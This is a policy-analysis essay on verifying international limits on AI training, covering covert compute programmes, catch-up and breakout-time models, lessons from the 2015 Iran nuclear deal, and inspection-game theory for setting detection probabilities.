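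The threat to rearm works better against a state that has to build its weapons from scratch than against one that already has ten hidden warheads. Building from scratch gives rivals time to rebuild their own weapons, but a state with hidden warheads can use them first on the depots and factories its rivals would need to rearm. The case for zero is therefore weakest against finished weapons that a state never declared.

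### Is breakout too easy for AI?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument about small arsenals to AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that any arms-control agreement around the time of superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. Each government would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to do the same.

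He explains his reasoning in a footnote. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme to build more could not have overturned the balance. Agreements are unstable when they reduce weapons to very low levels or when technology is changing fast, because a cheater can then overtake everyone else. An agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons would therefore be unstable, and so would a ban on AI development if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive.

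The comparison leaves out the time it takes to turn hidden chips into an advantage. A government can use a hidden warhead at once, so the left side of the inequality at the start of this section is close to zero. A secret AI programme is more like building a bomb from scratch, because the government must first use its hidden chips to train a better model, and then turn that model into a military or political advantage before its rival finds out and responds.

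In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs about twelve months of secret work to catch up with a rival that has halted. That could be long enough for the rival to discover the programme and restart its own. The estimate comes from an illustrative scenario, and it falls as computing capacity grows during the halt. It also does not apply to a country that starts level with its rival, because that country moves ahead as soon as its secret training succeeds. The remaining question is how large a lead it needs.

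Aschenbrenner expects the necessary lead to be small. Once AI can do AI research, he thinks it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, and the first superintelligent systems might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. In that case, the response window could close before inspectors agreed on what they had found. Some of the other routes to victory he imagines would take longer, such as swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, or robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A government would have to build all of this hardware first, so its rival would have more time to respond and more activity to notice.

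A rival with nuclear weapons would also be hard to disarm completely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that sabotage by miniature drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If so, a training ban looks more like the INF Treaty than a world without nuclear weapons, because the treaty banned one class of missile but left both sides able to retaliate. Aschenbrenner's conclusion then depends on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent quickly and almost completely. He thinks it likely could, but mostly cites hypothetical technologies.

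In other respects, though, AI is less forgiving than nuclear weapons. A thousand permitted warheads protect a country because some would survive an attack, but a thousand permitted training runs offer no such protection, since older models may be of little use against a much better one. A country that fell behind would have to catch up, which takes chips and researchers. The MIRI draft leaves registered chips in place, rather like Wiesner's weapons in their depots, so even a strict training ban need not take away the means of responding.

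The other difference is that hidden chips, unlike warheads, become more useful over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a job that takes 9,000 hidden chips today will take 3,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. A breach too small to matter when the governments sign could become dangerous later, even if the cheater never acquires another chip.

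## Estimate what secret training gains against a halted and a moving rival

A covert programme of a given size usually gains more against a rival that has halted than against one that is still doing research, because a discovery doesn't add to the programme's lead if the rival is making it too. The gain is about nine times as large in the example below, but the ratio depends on how research speed rises with computing power. The two gains are equal under some assumptions, and the gain against the moving rival is larger under others.

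This comparison holds the amount of hidden compute fixed. But a cap that leaves more chips in a country may let its government hide more of them, so the likely size of the covert programme also matters.

### The argument that a halt rewards cheating

*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a blog post replying to calls for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, argues that a pause would leave the most secretive groups in control of the most powerful AI. Each lab or government could join, openly refuse, or claim to join and carry on in secret, and those that kept their word would fall behind those that didn't. The post instead proposes making all developers publish their code and training data, and treating concealment as a crime.

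A commenter under the post says openness might change the incentive to develop AI in secret, because a secret developer would work alone while everyone else collaborates, whereas under a ban its competitors can't work at all.

Other commenters reply that secrecy is slow and hard to maintain. If three leading labs stopped and the fourth cheated, AI would still be delayed by the first three labs' lead over the fourth, plus the time the fourth lost to secrecy. Training a leading model takes many people, and an employer can't ask candidates whether they would keep a forbidden project quiet without revealing that it exists. Large chip clusters are also hard to build in secret, because governments can track chips from the factories.

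These are good reasons to expect a covert programme to be small and slow, but even a slow programme gains on a rival that has stopped. Openness doesn't remove the temptation either because, as the first commenter concedes, a secret developer could combine one discovery of its own with everything that others publish.

The same disagreement came up over Plan A. A member of the AI Futures Project thought that a covert programme with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while everyone else's AI kept improving, but might gain an advantage if the world had dismantled its chip industry. A critic replied that a better model would also be less useful in such a world. Under Plan A, a cheater could try to seize some of the many data centres and robots already in place, whereas after a shutdown it would first have to build them, and others would probably notice. A halt may therefore increase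 a cheater's lead in AI while reducing what it can do with that lead.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as Gan does, that research speed is the square root of research compute, so a country needs four times the compute to move twice as fast. An unrestrained country puts 100 units of compute into AI research and advances 10 points a month. Two countries start level and sign an agreement, and one of them hides 0.5 units of compute.

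Under a training ban, the rival makes no progress while the covert programme advances √0.5 = 0.71 points a month. The covert programme has 0.5% of the compute of an unrestrained programme but 7% of its speed, because progress scales with the square root of compute. Over a year, it builds a lead of 8.5 points, equal to about 26 days of unrestrained research.

Now suppose a compute cap allows each country 10 units for research in total. The rival advances √10 = 3.16 points a month. If the cheater adds its 0.5 units of hidden chips to its lawful work, it advances √10.5 = 3.24 points a month, so its lead grows by only 0.08 points a month. The gain is small because the cheater's lawful researchers have already run the most promising experiments, so the extra chips go to less promising ones.

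If the covert programme works entirely alone, it advances 0.71 a month while the rival advances 3.16, so the gap grows. Its government still has its lawful models, so it doesn't fall behind overall, but it gains nothing in return for the cost and risk of cheating.

Even the gain of 0.08 assumes that the secret and lawful teams share everything. A government could easily pass lawful findings to the covert team, but passing secret findings back would be riskier because inspectors might ask where they came from. The covert team would also have only its own 0.5 units for training the final model. But a cap might forbid some methods altogether, as the MIRI draft does by limiting larger runs to approved techniques. The rival has in effect halted work on the forbidden methods, so a covert programme that studied them could gain closer to 0.71.

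Even a very low cap makes a large difference under square-root returns. Allowing each side 1 unit cuts the cheater's gain from 0.71 to 0.22. Raising the cap from 10 units to 100 reduces the gain much less, from 0.08 to about 0.02.

The result changes if research speed rises with compute in some other way:

| Research speed | Gain against a halted rival | Gain under the cap, added to lawful work | Covert programme alone, against the rival's speed under the cap |
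|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.71 against 3.16 |
| Proportional to compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 against 10 |
| Compute to the power of 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 0.35 against 31.6 |

Each row uses a different scale for speed, so the figures are comparable only within a row. With proportional returns, an extra chip adds the same speed whether or not other chips are already at work, so the halt doesn't change the cheater's gain. With increasing returns, the hidden chips add nearly seven times as much speed to a lawful programme as they produce alone, so the halt reduces the cheater's gain. An isolated covert programme falls behind a moving rival in all three cases.

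Increasing returns would also make a small covert programme almost useless under a ban. Half a percent of the compute would give it 0.035% of the unrestrained speed, instead of 7%.

### What determines the returns

Returns diminish when researchers try their best ideas first, or when they run short of something other than chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several bottlenecks, including human labour, data and compute for experiments. For example, if AI agents can do only part of the research, adding chips to run more agents helps less and less unless the number of human researchers also grows.

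Some evidence suggests that a small programme could still find new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used in the original experiments. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these still needed many chips for a short test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some algorithmic improvements help models even at low levels of compute.

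Barnett found that the number of operations used in the experiments, excluding those that used a negligible number, had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. A covert programme with several hundred thousand chips could still run many experiments of that size.

But the published experiments understate how much compute the research needed, because they leave out failed attempts and, often, later tests on larger models. Barnett's count also gives a small improvement the same weight as a major one. If the most valuable innovations also needed the most compute, a programme that could make half of the innovations might achieve much less than half of the progress.

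Returns are closer to proportional when only chips are scarce, because twice as many chips then run twice as many useful experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers can replace compute. It found that they can hardly do so at all in the version of its model where experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A compute cap could create this shortage by cutting a country's chips while leaving its researchers in place. The ninefold difference in the example would then be too large.

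Increasing returns arise when a method works only above a certain size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the transformer as an example, because it brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Yet the transformer's inventors ran their original experiments on one machine with eight chips. A covert programme might therefore discover a valuable method with little compute but lack the hardware to benefit from it.

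According to the same paper, past data can't easily separate the two effects, because software and computing power improved together. Progress that seems to come from better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. Researchers might also work around a shortage of computing power, for instance by using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

Returns therefore seem most likely to diminish in the search for new methods and to increase in training a model on too few chips. The square root is a reasonable assumption for a covert programme large enough to run useful experiments, but none of these studies measures the exponent for a country working under a cap.

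### What the cheater learns from lawful research

A covert programme can also learn from research the agreement permits. This makes a moving rival less of an obstacle, because the cheater can use part of the rival's progress.

In the example, suppose the covert programme makes its own discoveries at 0.71 points a month and also receives some share of the rival's 3.16. It keeps up if that share is at least 78%. If it received everything, and none of its own discoveries overlapped with the rival's, it would gain 0.71 points a month on the rival, the same as against a halted one, so complete leakage could remove the advantage of a cap.

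A member of the AI Futures Project estimated how much progress would leak under three levels of secrecy. If developers published all their algorithms and training code but guarded their model weights, covert programmes could use about 38% of all progress. If selected auditors saw the research and passed on only information relevant to safety, the share would be 24%. If those auditors were almost completely isolated, it would be 7%. The 38% figure assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, two-thirds of which leaks, and half from computing power, where a tenth leaks through stolen weights.

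At 38%, the covert programme in the example would advance about 1.9 points a month and still fall behind. The estimates are rough judgements, but they explain why Plan A relies on adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because a covert programme can copy ideas but not data centres.

Leakage causes more trouble under a ban that covers training but not research, because the cheater can use new ideas to train a better model while the rival, which obeys the ban, cannot. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the annual gain in efficiency that range from threefold, the figure Scher and colleagues use, to sixtyfold. After one year, 0.5 units of hidden compute could therefore do training that had needed between 1.5 and 30 units. Progress would presumably be slower under a ban, since researchers could run fewer large experiments. Still, Barnett thinks governments would probably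 have to restrict some research to make a halt last more than a few months.

The gain from secret training also depends on when the halt begins. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If a ban came after models had learned to do AI research, a covert programme could run copies of them as researchers. It would need fewer people, and restrictions on human researchers would slow it less.

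### How much compute a government could hide

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese operation could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. This assumes that the operation began a year before the agreement and that the United States obtained no unambiguous evidence of it. One of the planners thinks the figure for an American programme would probably be similar, though the team has studied that case less closely.

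In one branch of the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029. Only about half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the covert programme has about 0.5% as much compute as the world's research effort. The example above uses the same ratio, with 0.5 hidden units against 100, but compares the programme with one unrestrained country.

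One reader asked why this programme needed more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. A planner replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the programme has very little. Square-root returns to compute would give a similar estimate, since a year's work takes about 14 years at 7% of full speed. The comparison is rough because the scenario also allows for leaked research.

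*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a rough check on the number of chips. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

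Several hundred thousand chips can cross a border despite official controls, but the smugglers only had to evade American export enforcement. A covert programme would have to gather its chips in working data centres and hide them from inspectors for years. It would also struggle to replace chips that failed. A critic of Plan A believes that most AI chips fail after about five years, and Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold.

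In the example, a government under the cap would have to hide about 5 units, ten times as many as under the ban, to gain the same 0.71 points a month. That could happen if installed compute grew tenfold and the hidden share stayed the same. It is less likely if inspectors track new chips well and the covert programme depends on old ones.

One planner estimates a chance of about 20% that, in the first ten years of Plan A, a covert programme would overtake the lawful developers or come close enough to force them to speed up. Lawful developers are halted during Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s, however many chips they own, which helps explain why the estimate is so high for a programme with so little compute. They would also stop advancing under a fixed cap once they had got as much as they could out of the permitted compute.

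### How long it takes to catch a halted leader

The example assumes the two countries start level. If the cheater starts behind, it first has to catch up, and Gan's first proposition gives how long that takes.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, called a. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, called δ. Once the leader halts, the gap G therefore changes at the rate:

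dG/dt = −a − δG

Solving this equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, where G₀ is the gap at the start of the halt:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

If the follower had been keeping pace before the halt, its speed was a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. With any diffusion, catching up takes longer than this lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

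In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. This requires diffusion to supply about 80% of its progress at the start, closing roughly 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Without diffusion, it would need 29 months to catch up through its own research at constant speed.

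Gan assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and calculates how much diffusion they imply. If the catch-up time stayed at twelve months, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81% for the six-month lag.

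If the follower relied less on diffusion, it would catch up sooner, because its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. In Gan's full model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

Gan also assumes that the follower continues its whole normal research programme in secret. A covert programme with 0.5% of the normal programme's compute would do its own research at 7% of the speed, and the constant-speed formula would give a catch-up time of about 30 months. Catching up would take only two and a half times as long with 200 times less compute because, in the formula, the follower still absorbs the leader's knowledge at the old rate. A very small programme might lack the chips to use what it learned, so it could take longer.

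### When a moving leader stays ahead

Gan's second proposition covers a leader that slows down instead of stopping. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap changes at the rate:

dG/dt = v − a − δG

The gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, the level at which the leader's progress offsets the follower's. If v ≥ a, the gap never reaches zero, so the follower never overtakes. If v < a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

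To keep its lead, the leader has to match only the speed of the follower's own research, because diffusion stops once there is nothing left to copy. In the six-month case, a leader moving at half the speed of that research would lose its lead after about 16 months, compared with 12 if it halted. A leader moving at twice the speed of that research would never lose it.

But a leader can stay ahead and still lose most of its safety margin. If the leader moves at twice the speed of the follower's own research, the gap shrinks until the follower could catch up about five months after a halt. To keep the original twelve months, the leader would have to match the follower's total speed, which is 4.9 times the speed of the follower's own research.

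In Gan's calibration, the leader needs very little compute to stay ahead of the follower. When they are equally capable, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's full speed, which the leader reaches by putting half its compute into research. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader needs 0.5 × 0.131² = 0.0086, or about 0.86% of its compute, provided research capacity grows equally fast on both sides. If the leader used only 0.5%, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

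Staying just ahead is also not the safest choice in this model. If the leader keeps its normal safety research and uses the smallest share that preserves its lead until it finishes, the chance of a catastrophe is 72%. Raising the share to 2.5% lowers that chance to 57%, because the leader finishes sooner and, in Gan's baseline, its finishing also ends the danger from the follower.

Gan derives this rule for unilateral restraint, in which the leader slows down while the follower races openly. Under an agreement, the follower would have to hide its extra research, so the leader could probably stay ahead of an isolated covert programme with even less compute. But a cap also allows the follower lawful research, and its lawful and secret research together may outpace the leader's lawful research. In the example, the cheating follower advances 3.24 points a month on its own research and the leader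 only 3.16, so the rule no longer protects the lead, though the lead would shrink slowly.

### Overtaking without finishing first

A follower that overtakes a halted leader may still lose the race. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader after 12 months. Even if the leader waits out the whole pause, it is still the first to reach the final milestone (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field), in month 39.6.

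The follower loses its advantage because it has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with all the computing power it accumulated during the pause. If the two countries had equal computing power, the follower's own research would be much faster, and the leader could not count on overtaking it again.

The payoff T for the follower in Gan's main case therefore depends on what it can do while temporarily ahead. If it can use its better AI to disable the leader's programme or gain lasting control, being ahead for two years could decide the outcome. But if only the first country to reach the final milestone wins, cheating gives this follower no decisive advantage, even if nobody responds before the pause ends.

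## Estimate the breakout time

How much a government could do with a secret lead depends on how capable its AI has become, as well as on how far behind its rival is. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the level an agreement permits to a stated dangerous or decisive capability:

breakout time = remaining distance ÷ speed

Suppose the two countries in the invented example start level, and the dangerous capability is 120 points beyond the permitted level. After a year, a covert programme with 0.5 units of compute leads a halted rival by 8.5 points but still has 111.5 points to go. If both countries instead comply with a cap, neither gains a lead, but both move closer to the dangerous level, and either could then reach it sooner by cheating. The lead affects who would win a race, while the breakout time limits how long the other side has to notice a violation and respond.

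### How the Iran deal gained a year

The best-known use of breakout time is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. A former White House official, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), explained that the year was supposed to leave enough time for an international response.

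Nuclear breakout time was the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts this amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units.

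Before the deal, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that one bomb would take about 5,000 of these units starting from natural uranium. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, each doing about one unit a year, so this would take 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months. But Iran also had a large stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5%. Starting from that stock required much less work, which cut the time to three months.

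The deal increased the distance and reduced the speed. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* gives the main figures:

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year, for at least ten years |

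Simple division shows roughly what each limit contributed. Without the stock, Iran's 9,000 working centrifuges would need nearly seven months instead of three. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 raises that to about twelve months. The calculation leaves out the 300 kilograms Iran could keep, which would shorten the time. It also assumes every centrifuge did one unit a year, when many did less, which would lengthen it. The result is still close to the official estimate.

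Because the stock and the centrifuges both affect breakout time, negotiators could allow more of one in return for less of the other. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that Iran could break out within four weeks if it had 1,800 kilograms of 3.5% uranium and roughly 30,000 first-generation centrifuges. With only 300 kilograms, it would need about 65,000.

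The one-year estimate was less exact than it sounded. *Uranium*, a chapter of an expert guide to the deal, reports that some specialists thought Iran could shorten the time by a few months or more by improving its centrifuges, rearranging them or reinstalling those in storage. The amount of uranium assumed necessary for a bomb was also partly a convention. The IAEA's quantity corresponds to about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but JINSA (2022), another American think tank, thinks 20 could be enough. At the same enrichment rate, Iran would produce that amount in about eight and a half months instead of twelve.

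### What the year left out

A country that has produced weapons-grade uranium still has to build the weapon. In 2015, American intelligence agencies thought the remaining steps would take Iran a year. But Iran could do that work while enriching uranium, so the estimate for a complete bomb was also about one year. Others expected the later steps to take longer. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) mentions a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran would need six months to produce the uranium and two years to build a bomb.

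The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, where inspectors would notice quickly. But the Congressional Research Service says the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Defense One points out that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer, because Iran could not draw on its declared centrifuges and uranium. However, Iran could start without anybody knowing. An open breakout in AI would likewise be faster than a covert programme but easier to detect.

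A government can have a short breakout time without having decided to cheat. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half between early 2019 and June 2020, but the Arms Control Association argued that Iran was pressuring the other parties rather than rushing to build a bomb. Iran had announced its breaches in advance, and it could reverse them.

### How the year disappeared

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2020, estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. In March 2022 an American official put it at as little as a week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week".

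American officials thought that going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and no agreement could take that knowledge away. An AI agreement would face the same problem. It could make developers delete a model or put chips into storage, but their researchers would still know how they had built the model.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran still has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran can reliably estimate its breakout time without knowing how much usable uranium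 and how many working centrifuges it has left.

Breakout time would have fallen even if everyone had kept the deal. From year 11, Iran could start replacing its old centrifuges with more powerful ones. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's unpublished plan, estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Barack Obama told NPR that a more relevant worry was years 13 to 15, when breakout times might have shrunk "almost down to zero". The limit on the uranium stock would still have applied, but faster centrifuges would have offset its effect. A compute cap that rises on a schedule can also shorten breakout time, even if everyone complies.

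### Setting an AI limit by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the Iran deal's method to an AI pause. Governments would set the limit low enough that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Gravely dangerous AI might mean AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that makes biological attacks possible.

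Breakout time is a better basis for a limit than the safety of the permitted models alone. A harmless model could still be too advanced to permit if it were only a few months' work away from a dangerous one. The proposal's target includes a large margin because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. If the real breakout time were one year instead of three, governments would still have some time to react.

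The limit could also move down. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, the body supervising the pause might order developers to delete the best permitted model and return to the previous one. If somebody released a model above the limit, the supervisors would reduce the number of chips each owner could hold. Governments could also set a lower capability limit from the start in exchange for allowing more chips. The proposal suggests that permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

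As a rough guide, if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the example, doubling the chips makes a violator 1.4 times as fast. To keep the same breakout time, the dangerous capability then has to be 1.4 times as far from the permitted level. Lengthening the breakout time by removing chips requires deep cuts. With 120 points to go, 100 units of chips allow a breakout in 12 months. Extending that to two years would mean cutting the chips to 25 units, and three years would mean cutting them to 11.

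Lowering the permitted capability instead is difficult for a different reason. The proposal estimates that, at current speed, AI is only one to two years from fully automating its own research. If so, a two-to-three-year target already requires fewer chips, weaker models or both. The proposal tentatively suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But anyone can download open-weight models, and the proposal estimates that the best of these are only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

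If the 120 points started from the best closed models, deleting those models would add at most 60 to 80 points, or six to eight months of unrestrained research. A violator with 100 units would then need 18 to 20 months. The real delay would probably be smaller, since researchers would remember how they had built the deleted models. A government might also keep a secret copy of the weights and start its breakout from the old level.

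AI also has no equivalent of the separative work unit. American officials had years of inspection reports on Iran's first-generation centrifuges. The Arms Control Association cites a report that they also ran some of these centrifuges themselves to check their assumptions. With AI, governments would have to estimate both how far away the danger is and how fast a violator would approach it. Two governments could agree on a two-year target and still disagree about which models meet it.

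### Why the last stretch may take the least time

The proposal argues that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI would take less time than going from 60% to 80%, because each new model helps researchers build the next one. Allowing slightly more capable models could therefore greatly shorten the breakout time.

In Gan's model, going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. A limit set at the halfway point would therefore leave about three months, compared with nine if progress were steady.

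Part of this acceleration comes from growth in computing power, which an agreement might prevent. The rest comes from AI, which Gan assumes will make research ten times as productive by the end of the stretch. Under that assumption, even with a fixed amount of compute, the second half would take only about a quarter of the total time. The last fifth would take about 6.5%, instead of the 20% it would take at a constant pace.

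The tenfold figure is an assumption, and shortages of chips or experimental data could make the real acceleration smaller. But if AI already helps with research, progress is unlikely to stay at a constant speed through a long breakout. Governments that underestimated the acceleration and permitted too much might discover the mistake only after a violator had started. If they set the limit too low, they would go without some useful AI, but they could permit it later.

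The proposal contrasts AI with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb doesn't make the other half any quicker to produce. That is true of the quantity of material, but the enrichment percentage can mislead just as much as measures of AI progress can. Enriching natural uranium to 5% takes 70% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), and enriching it to 20% takes about 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

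Uranium enriched to 20% therefore looks far from the 90% used in weapons but needs relatively little more work to get there. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that Iran's stock of 60% uranium and its better centrifuges allow secret sites to be smaller and easier to hide. Scores on AI tests could also mislead governments about how much work remains. A model that scored 80% on a test of dangerous abilities might need much less than a fifth of the total work to reach 100%.

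### Breakout under a ban and a cap

In the invented example, each country has 100 units of compute, and the dangerous capability is 120 points away when the agreement begins. A training ban might leave all the chips in other uses, such as serving customers. A government that openly broke the ban could put all 100 units into research, advance 10 points a month and reach the dangerous level in 12 months.

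If the ban instead removed those chips and left only 0.5 hidden units, a covert programme would advance 0.71 points a month and need about 170 months, or 14 years. Both agreements forbid the same training, so the whole difference comes from the chips that remain.

Under a compute cap of 10 units for research, each country lawfully advances 3.16 points a month, which covers 76 of the 120 points in two years. A country that has kept its other chips can then put all 100 units into research and cover the remaining 44 points in 4.4 months. The breakout time has fallen by almost two-thirds over those two years, even though nobody has cheated.

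| Agreement | Compute available to a violator | Breakout time at the start | Breakout time after two years of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, other chips kept | 100 units | 12 months | 12 months |
| Ban, other chips removed | 0.5 hidden units | 170 months | 170 months |
| Cap, other chips kept | 100 units | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| Cap, other chips removed | 10 permitted and 0.5 hidden units | 37 months | 14 months |

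The rule determines how far AI capability remains from the dangerous level, and the available compute determines how fast a violator can close that gap. After two years, a cap with the other chips removed leaves slightly more time than a ban with them in place. That advantage lasts only until about month 26, because lawful research under the cap keeps narrowing the gap. After 38 months, lawful research reaches the dangerous level without any violation. A cap may therefore need a separate ceiling on capability, or a date by which research stops.

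A ban keeps the distance constant only if it also stops progress in algorithms and training data. Finke expects that progress to continue even if training compute is capped below what developers commonly use (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). The MIRI draft restricts research in order to stop it.

The 170-month estimate applies only to a government that stays hidden and never obtains more chips. A government that gave up secrecy could try to rebuild its computing power. According to Finke, the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. If a government could get enough chips and restore its 100 units in that time, it would reach the dangerous level after 16 to 24 months. Removing chips therefore gives much less protection if their owner can easily retrieve them from storage or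 get new ones from a factory.

The long figures are also too optimistic because they assume research proceeds at a constant speed. If AI made research ten times as productive by the time it reached the dangerous level, as in Gan's model, the covert programme would need about 66 months instead of 170. An open breakout from the original level would take 4.7 months instead of 12. Under the cap, lawful research alone would reach the dangerous level in about 15 months, before the end of the second year. More efficient algorithms or a growing stock of chips would shorten all these times.

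## Calculate the detection probability that deterrence needs

The breakout time limits how long inspectors have to find a violation. They don't have to be certain of finding it to deter cheating, because a government should keep the agreement if cheating would leave it worse off on average.

A government that cheats on a compliant rival gets T if nobody finds out in time. Let P be its payoff if inspectors catch it within the response window, and p the probability that they do. Cheating is then worth pP + (1 − p)T on average, and complying pays at least as much if:

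p ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. The numerator is what a government gains by cheating successfully instead of complying, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between succeeding and getting caught.

In Gan's baseline, T is 3.2 and C is 2.5. A rival that discovers the cheating restarts its own programme, so the cheater is then in an open race and P equals R, which is 1.0. The threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Inspectors who missed two violations out of three could still deter cheating, provided the government weighed its chances this way and knew how likely it was to be caught.

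### Why inspectors choose at random

This calculation belongs to the theory of inspection games, which model a contest between an inspector and a party that may gain by breaking a rule. The American arms-control agency commissioned some of the first serious studies in the early 1960s. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the other party to comply, even though that party would plan any violation strategically.

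*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same calculation to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket pays nothing if no inspector comes (T = 0) and a fine if one does (P = −fine), while a passenger with a ticket pays the fare (C = −fare). The threshold is therefore the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, inspectors would have to check one trip in twenty. Avenhaus found that Munich's real figures roughly fitted this rule. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because regular fare-dodgers often recognised them before they could check anyone.

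Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as items coming off an assembly line or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. For an AI agreement, suppose inspectors may visit a data centre in four months of the year, and each visit reveals any violation in that month. If they always come in March, June, September and December, the government can safely cheat in April. If they pick the four months at random, every month is equally risky, and a government that has to choose in advance which month to cheat in gets caught one time in three. That is just enough to deter it in Gan's baseline.

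But the government can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) points out that in Dresher's game it always knows how many inspections remain. It can comply until the fourth visit is over and then cheat in whatever time is left. If the four months are chosen purely at random, there is a two-thirds chance that the last visit comes before December, and a government that waits for it runs no risk.

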